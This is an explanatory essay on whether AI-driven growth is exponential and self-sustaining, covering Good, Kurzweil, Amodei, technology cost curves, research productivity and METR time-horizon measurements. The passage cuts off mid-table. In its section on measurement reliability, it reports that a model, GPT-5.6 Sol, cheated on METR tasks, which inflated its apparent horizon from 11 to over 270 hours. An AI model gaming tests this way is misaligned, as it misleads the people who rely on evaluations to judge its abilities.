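# Is AI-driven technological growth exponential, and has it decoupled from human innovation?

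## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought. The leading systems of 2026 are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code. They can now write software for hours without a person steering each step. The companies that build them also use them in their own research, so each generation helps produce the next. The usual claim based on this loop is that AI improves exponentially, that human researchers no longer set the pace, and that technology as a whole is starting to follow the same pattern.

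The claim combines three statements: growth is exponential, it is independent of human innovation, and it extends from AI to technology in general. These concern the shape, cause and reach of the growth, and each could be true while the others are false.

### From Good to Amodei

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine as able as a young Newton. People would teach it about its own construction, then ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. At that stage there would be "an explosive development in science", far faster than any before. Medicine would make large advances from one month to the next, and the people who had been doing the research "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

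The version that people still quote appeared three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens a survey of more than two dozen publications with this passage, and most of the later definitions in it are variations on the same loop.

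Good gave no growth rate, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology provides the tools for building the next, and that technology of every kind therefore improves by a constant factor per period, or faster. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He drew similar curves for DNA sequencing, computer memory and communications. He thought people were still part of the process, and wrote that every point on those curves "represents an intense human drama of innovation and competition".

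Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the most prominent recent statement of the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote in September that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. As evidence he cited accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about themselves. In the same month he told CBS News that AI was developing at an "exponential" rate. That is a different claim, because exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, whereas "drastically faster" means the rate has gone up. He also did not describe recursive self-improvement as complete. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for speed limits "to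 prevent full recursive self-improvement".

The popular claim combines ideas that Good, Kurzweil and Amodei presented separately. Good described machines replacing human scientists in every field, but did not describe a growth curve. Kurzweil described exponential growth in every field, with people still doing the inventing. Amodei describes AI driving progress, but only in AI itself. A 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing comes closer to the whole claim. It describes several measures of AI's ability to do real work as rising at a "better than exponential rate", and contrasts them with institutions "that move at the speed of people".

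### Linear, exponential and faster

People often use "exponential" to mean "fast". The word has an exact meaning, and small numbers are enough to show it.

| Kind of growth | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential: multiply by 2 each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

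Linear growth adds a constant amount, so its percentage growth rate falls (from 100% in the first year of the table to 20% in the last). Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, so its doubling time stays the same. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The super-exponential series in the table still has a finite value in every year, however far anyone extends it.

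Some super-exponential series reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and takes one year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, with the doubling time halving at each step. It reaches 2 after one year, 4 after 1.5 years, 8 after 1.75 and 16 after 1.875. The waiting times 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of the second year. A smooth curve through these points has the formula 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years, and it has no value at t = 2. Mathematicians say that the curve diverges in finite time and call that point a singularity. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, use "Type I" for explosions in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, and "Type II" for those that reach infinity by a fixed date. Kurzweil often uses the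 word singularity, but he predicted growth rates that "remain finite".

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, sets out a common way of modelling these cases. Capability A grows at the rate k·Aʳ, where k is a constant. Growth is linear if r = 0, exponential if r = 1, and diverges in finite time if r is above 1 (the halving series has r = 2). The essay points out that this formula leaves out an intermediate kind of growth, which is faster than any exponential but never diverges. It also shows that divergence requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. If every doubling in the halving series needed a new generation of AI, and no laboratory could build a generation in less than a month, the series would break off after four doublings. Growth from then on could be very fast but still only exponential. Hardly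 anyone who uses these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity, because the models describe growth only for a limited period, before other factors take over.

### Why the curve does not reveal its cause

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upward represent multiplication by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line and super-exponential growth as a line that bends upward. The shape of the line doesn't show what caused the growth. A capability measure that doubles every year would produce the same line whether developers doubled their budget every year and each dollar bought as much progress as before, or the budget stayed flat and better AI tools doubled the results each year.

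An upward bend is no more conclusive than a straight line, as Kurzweil's own model illustrates. In its basic form, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. This feedback produces plain exponential growth. To match his historical chart, which bends upward, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, which he assumes grows exponentially by itself. With that addition, his equations give a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The final formula he prints is a slower curve, with the square of time in the exponent, but the equations before it lead to the double exponential.) So in his model, technology's feedback on itself produces exponential growth, which accelerates only because spending also grows.

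*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a chain of cycles, in which a small improvement in one cycle can lead to a larger or smaller one in the next. In the model, improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without this amplification. The steepness of a progress chart is therefore weak evidence for or against such feedback.

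### Three senses of decoupling

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and others for AI development that needs no people. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* uses it in the last sense. "Decoupled from human innovation" is similarly ambiguous, with at least three senses that need separate names.

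*Delegation* means that AI does a large share of the work of research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes delegation when he says that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. *Speed-up* means that progress is faster than it would have been without AI tools. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps accelerating while human labour, computing hardware and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

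Suppose a laboratory finds ten improvements to its models one year and thirty the next, after AI takes over most of its programming. It also triples its staff and hardware in the second year. If the extra people and machines would have produced thirty improvements anyway, the laboratory has delegated work to AI without speeding up its research. If a rival makes the same gain with the same staff and hardware, and new AI tools are the only change, those tools have sped up its research by a factor of three.

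The rival does not yet have self-sustaining acceleration. If each improvement raises capability by 2%, ten improvements a year produce annual growth of about 22%, and thirty produce about 81%. If the rival keeps finding thirty a year, its growth rate has jumped once and then stayed constant, so growth is exponential both before and after the jump. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean finding thirty, then forty-five, then eighty in successive years with the same staff and hardware, because each batch of improvements makes the AI better at finding the next.

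Delegating work to AI may not speed up research much. If an experiment takes one day of programming and nine days of running on the laboratory's chips, an AI that programs instantly shortens it only from ten days to nine. The chips are a *bottleneck*, an input whose scarcity limits the whole output because other inputs cannot replace it.

None of the three senses requires that people have become dispensable. A laboratory could get a large speed-up from AI and still come to a halt without its staff. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed three milestones for how dispensable people are, which Cunningham includes in his survey. At "adequacy", a field could just barely produce something with no people in it. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would do better without people.

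### What goes into AI progress

Research on this question often considers four inputs: researchers, compute, data and algorithms. Researchers have the ideas, design the experiments and judge the results. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that chips carry out. Developers use part of it for experiments and part to run finished models, and *training compute* is the amount used to train a model. Data are the texts, code and tasks a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods used to train and run it. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures progress in these methods. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a method reaches last year's level with half the training compute.

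Unlike earlier research tools, AI lets one of these inputs stand in for another. In the models that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reviews, AI labour equals compute multiplied by the AI's computational efficiency, so a company that doubles this efficiency can run twice as many artificial researchers on the chips it already owns. How well these artificial researchers replace the scarce inputs is an empirical question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute.

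Economists express such relationships as *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute for experiments makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling that compute speeds up improvement by about 41%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI development as a set of loops made of such links and shows that the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Weak links therefore compound, so three elasticities of 0.8 in one loop give a product of only about 0.5.

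A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are too weak to make acceleration self-sustaining, though they appear to be getting stronger. It was published in the same month as Amodei's essay and does not contradict it, because Amodei describes a speed-up, and Cunningham and colleagues deny only that the speed-up currently sustains itself.

### What would confirm or refute each part

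Timing the doublings of a single measure tests whether growth is exponential. A steady doubling time over several doublings confirms exponential growth, a lengthening one refutes it, and a shortening one points to faster-than-exponential growth. The measure needs room to grow, because a test score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long. The record also has to be long enough, since the exponential and super-exponential series in the table share their first two values, and errors in real measurements would obscure the difference in the next one or two. Even a long record of exponential growth does not guarantee that it will continue. Kurzweil himself held that every particular technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, and that the total keeps growing only because a new technology takes over in time.

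The three senses of decoupling need different evidence. Delegation is the easiest to observe, because a company can measure how much of its code or how many of its experiments came from AI. Showing a speed-up requires a comparison with what the same people would have achieved without the tools. Researchers can estimate that with a trial in which only some participants may use AI, or by checking whether progress has grown faster than the staff and compute behind it. If progress has risen only as much as expected from those inputs, there is no speed-up.

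Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest kind to test, because the leading laboratories keep adding people and chips, so nobody can observe what would happen if they stopped. Researchers can only estimate the elasticities or wait for growth in one of the inputs to slow. If growth in compute slowed and AI progress slowed with it, that would mean progress still depended on the outside input. If progress kept accelerating anyway, that would be strong evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

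Because the claim extends beyond AI, testing it requires measuring how fast new drugs, materials and ordinary software appear, and how fast output per worker grows. If many of these measures rose above their old trends in the fields that use AI most, that would support the claim. Cunningham and colleagues model the case that would count against it, in which AI systems improve at AI research benchmarks but not at broader, economically valuable tasks. This worry is as old as the claim, and the editor of Good's 1962 essay warned in a closing note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. A flat trend in the first few years would not refute the claim outright, because laboratories, factories and clinical trials take time to adopt new tools.

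## How fast technology advanced when people did the research

Many technologies improved exponentially long before AI took any part in research. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers later found steady percentage improvement in other computer hardware, such as hard disks, and then in products unrelated to computers.

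### Decades of exponential improvement

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each technology's data and tested how well each formula predicted costs in the later years. A formula in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year was nearly as accurate as the best one. Information technology improved faster than the other technologies, but its cost curves had roughly the same shape.

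In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found a statistically significant fall in cost for 53 technologies in a similar collection of 66. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into percentages and halving times.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
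| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

Costs fell by 30% a year or more for only five of the 53 technologies: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. For the others, costs fell by no more than about 12% a year. Some technologies did not get cheaper. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive.

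These collections probably overstate how common steady improvement is, because both teams took whatever data they could find, and a technology that people abandoned early is unlikely to leave a long record of costs. Many of the series are also too short to tell exponential growth from something slightly faster. Computing has one of the longest records. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found super-exponential improvement in computers over long periods, meaning that the growth rate itself rose, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

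Rates of improvement have been measured directly for only a few dozen technologies. Earlier work, summarised in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), measured 28 of them and found rates from 3% to 65% a year. It also found that a technology's rate of improvement correlates with how recent its patents are and how often other patents cite them. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They predicted a rate for every domain using a later version of the patent-based method, which looks at how central a domain's patents are in the citation network.

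The average predicted rate is about 19% a year, but a minority of very fast domains pulls it up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, which means a doubling time of about six years or longer. Only 201 domains, roughly one in nine, beat the 36.5% that the method predicts for computer chips. According to MIT News, in *A comprehensive study of technological change*, these fast domains mostly involve software and algorithms. In the published version of the research, the slowest domain is hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 2% a year, and the fastest is a type of system for exchanging information, at 216%. (The extremes in the preprint were 1.9% and 228.8%.)

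The highest rates in this range are the least reliable. The fastest of the 28 measured technologies improved by 65% a year, so a prediction of 216% extends the method far beyond its data. Singh says that long performance records for software have "rarely, if ever, been made". The lower and middle rates are more reliable, and they imply that AI would need to improve faster than about 40% a year to outpace even the chips it runs on.

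### Production grew exponentially too

Under Moore's law, taken literally, progress depends only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, derived from aircraft manufacturing. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the same percentage, because people learn by making things.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law predicted costs slightly better than Moore's, but the two were hard to tell apart because production had also grown exponentially in almost every case. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production rises by 30% a year, production doubles about every 2.6 years and the cost falls by 24% with each doubling. The same record then fits both Moore's law, as a constant percentage fall per year, and Wright's law, as a constant percentage fall per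 doubling of production. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When forecasts from one law had large errors, forecasts from the other usually did too.

If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but under Wright's law each further halving would take longer than the last. For space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that a 1% increase in the total payload capacity ever launched goes with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram. At that rate, each doubling of the total lowers the cost by about 21%, so halving the cost takes about three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the total.

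### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Cumulative production is only a rough measure of the effort put into improving a technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort more directly. They divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the effective number of researchers. They then divide the technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

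Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If 100 researchers had been enough for growth of 40% a year at the start, each would have contributed 0.4 percentage points. Four decades later, 1,800 researchers would have been needed for the same 40%, or about 0.02 points each. The growth rate stayed constant because the industry added researchers about as fast as their productivity fell.

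The number of researchers rose 18-fold over 40 years, while chip density doubled every two years, so each of the 20 doublings needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level and each doubling had taken 15% longer instead, the industry would have completed only about 10 doublings in those 40 years, and the tenth would have taken around seven years. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser instead of about a million times. Progress would still have been large, but slower than exponential.

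Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to answer the objection that economy-wide figures can make research productivity appear to fall when it has not. If the number of products grows, a country can have more researchers without having more of them working on each product. Total research effort then rises, but no single product improves faster. This does not explain the fall in research productivity for chips, because those researchers were all working on one kind of product.

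They found similar declines in agriculture, medicine and individual firms. According to MIT Sloan's summary, research productivity in drug development, measured by new approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration, fell by 3.5% a year. Firms needed about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to get the same results. But productivity in cancer research, measured by years of life saved per published study, rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. Research in a young field can therefore get easier before it gets harder, and it is unclear which stage AI research is in.

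Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on an earlier draft, questions whether a constant percentage is the right standard for saying that ideas have become "harder" to find. If chip density rises a millionfold and the number of researchers 18-fold, each researcher adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. By that measure, research has become far more productive. But the percentage is still the relevant unit for explaining what kept the growth exponential. Bloom and colleagues' result can hold even if each researcher achieves more each year in absolute terms.

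The newest challenge concerns the economy as a whole. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues matched patents to US firms over 46 years, which let them study how many ideas researchers produce separately from how much growth follows from those ideas. Patents per researcher rose, and they found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. The link between patents and firms' growth stayed fairly stable, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents fell.

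If Fort and colleagues are right, weak economic growth has another cause and is poor evidence that research has become less productive. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, since a company can file more of them for legal reasons without inventing more. Fort and colleagues' findings give no reason to doubt Bloom and colleagues' comparison of research effort with chip density, which doesn't depend on patents or economic growth.

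### The dispute over disruptive research

Researchers also debate whether new work has become less original. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each one by how later work cited it. A later paper that cites the original but none of its references counts as +1, because the original is taken to have replaced what came before. A later paper that cites both counts as −1, and one that cites only the references counts as 0. The score is the average of these values. If six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

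Average disruptiveness scores fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about constant, and the averages fell because the number of other works grew.

Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later work as citing them, so any citation gives the paper a perfect score of +1. Such gaps are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder (2024) found a related problem with patents in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* The original analysis left out citations to patents from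 before 1976, which inflated the scores of patents from the following years. Correcting the error removed much of the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant even with the data and exclusions that Holst and colleagues prefer. A decline may therefore be real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers treat missing references, and the original 90% figure is unreliable.

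Measures that use the text of patents avoid the problem of missing references. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 11 million US patents from 1969 to 2024, in which language software sorted inventions by novelty. The total number of patents grew exponentially, but the number of radical inventions has been flat since the early 2000s. This resembles the constant number of highly disruptive works that Park and colleagues found and fits Bloom and colleagues' account of rising effort and steady results. However, the article is a university's summary of its own research and doesn't give the threshold used to separate radical inventions from routine ones.

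Its results for AI also suggest that a count of radical patents would have been a poor guide to how fast AI was improving. Radical patents on neural networks, the technique behind language models, surged between 2015 and 2019, and the project's index of transformative innovation in the field then fell back to its pre-2015 level. Yet the most capable language models all came after 2019. Either AI companies made those later gains mainly by enlarging and refining existing methods, or their most important ideas never appeared in patents.

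### Growth over thousands of years

The records above cover about a century at most. Over much longer periods, growth seems to have sped up, and some economists attribute this to a feedback loop between people and technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) sets out the argument. In this account, more people had more ideas, which improved technology and produced more food. While most of humanity lived near subsistence, the extra food led to a larger population, and the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. If a population of 100 million grew by 0.1% a year, one of 200 million would grow by 0.2%, so each doubling would take about half as long as the one before, as in the halving series in the previous section.

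Kremer compared this model with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that larger populations did grow faster until about the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. This evidence covers too few regions to prove the theory, but it doesn't depend on the ancient population estimates.

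In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) fitted a different curve to similar data, a series of separate exponential periods. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate was steady within each period and rose more than a hundredfold at each transition. Hanson noted that another jump of that size would bring a doubling time of days or weeks, though he called the evidence for one weak. In Kremer's model, growth continuously accelerates itself, whereas in Hanson's it can stay at a constant rate for thousands of years until something new changes it.

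The data may not be good enough to choose between them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too rough to show much about how growth rates changed from one era to the next. The clearest acceleration on record came around the Industrial Revolution. Either a smooth feedback process or a single transition with its own causes could have produced it, and one event isn't enough to show that growth generally speeds up.

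Kremer's loop broke down in the twentieth century because families in richer countries had fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people. The world's population growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, but research effort has continued to grow. The research effort behind chips rose 18-fold while the world's population only about doubled, so nearly all of the increase came from putting a larger share of people and money into chip research. That share can't grow forever, and progress that depends on it will slow unless research becomes more productive or something other than people starts doing the research.

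## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, so it is clear what it means to say that chip density doubles every two years. AI capability is harder to measure. Developers usually test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and benchmark scores stop at 100%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models reach the top of a test soon after it appears, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. Tracking a long trend requires a scale that has no upper limit. METR built one in hours of human work, and the research organisation Epoch AI built another in points. Progress looks exponential on METR's scale and close to a straight line on Epoch's, even for the same models.

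### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *time horizon* measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Version 1.1 of its task collection, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a long one, which is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals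 with about five years' experience, who get the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. In the last step, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. Its formula is

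P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is exactly one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On METR's older task collection, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Its odds of success therefore rose from 1:1 on a 137-minute task to 4:1 on a 25-minute one, which makes b about 0.8 and means that halving a task's length multiplied the odds by about 1.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would have reached 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

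A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times since 2019

The table shows some of the models that held the record, or came close, when they appeared.

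| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
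| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first five estimates come from METR's January release, and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Between Opus 4.6 and Astra, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When it added the result in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since built a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The figure for Astra is second-hand, from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

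In January METR fitted exponential curves to the horizon using three different start dates. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would multiply in a year by 3.6, about 7 and about 17, respectively. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the longest fit uses the old estimates for them.

The doubling times from the three fits differ too much for growth to have been exponential at one rate since 2019. Either the rate rose once, around 2024, and has been steady since, or it is still rising and the growth is super-exponential. In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time, and the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison ended in March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

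Later data mostly favour a single rise in the growth rate. Poleg's online dashboard, which uses METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Both are almost the same as in January, although the record had more than doubled since then. According to Faisal, the November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is longer than the 89 days in the January table, but the new task collection makes the comparison loose. The date of the rise is less certain. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the older collection and estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those estimates, most of the change came after 2024.

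Forecasts are a useful check because nobody could fit them to the results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. A working week is about twice that, so the long-run trend was clearly too slow. The super-exponential forecast in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, was too fast. A commenter under tdo's post read its curve as giving an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models reached that a few months late, in early 2026. But by November, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months.

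### How far the hours can be trusted

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks in version 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves most of the long tasks, too few failures remain to pin down the task length at which its success rate falls. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three doublings, or about a year of progress at recent rates. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact.

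The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make growth look faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

A statistical error mattered less. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explained that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a technique that discourages a fit from taking extreme values. The correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress. It changed older models' horizons less. The first five rows of the table predate the correction.

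Cheating has a much larger effect. METR's June estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. For this model, that scoring choice affects the estimate more than rerunning the test would. The two figures are about four and a half doublings apart, or roughly a year and a half of progress at recent rates.

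METR's time horizons also come from unusually tidy tasks, with full instructions and a program that can check the answer. The people it times have never seen the project before, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models reach 80% success on that real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

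That gap concerns the level of capability, and a trend can be exponential at any level. Naam also argues that the growth is slower, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much less between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. But growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents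 as the models improved, and this possibility weakens both arguments.

### The same progress as a straight line

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, without using human working time. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch relies on the benchmarks that models have in common. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and model B has been tested only on the hard one and scores 50%. B is probably more capable than A, and would probably do very well on the easy benchmark.

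To turn such comparisons into numbers, Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that the expected score follows a logistic curve, with the odds of success equal to e raised to the power a × (C − D), where each benchmark has its own constant a. Epoch then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The fit determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch has to choose where zero lies and how large one point is, as Celsius did for temperature.

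METR's formula has the same structure as Epoch's. Its odds of success are (h/t)ᵇ, which equals e raised to the power b × (ln h − ln t). Here ln h, the natural logarithm of the horizon, corresponds to capability in Epoch's formula, and ln t, the natural logarithm of human time, corresponds to difficulty. If both methods measure the same thing, each doubling of the horizon should correspond to a fixed number of ECI points. Naam reports that this is roughly true, with about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon.

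Four models that have a value on both scales make the difference visible.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
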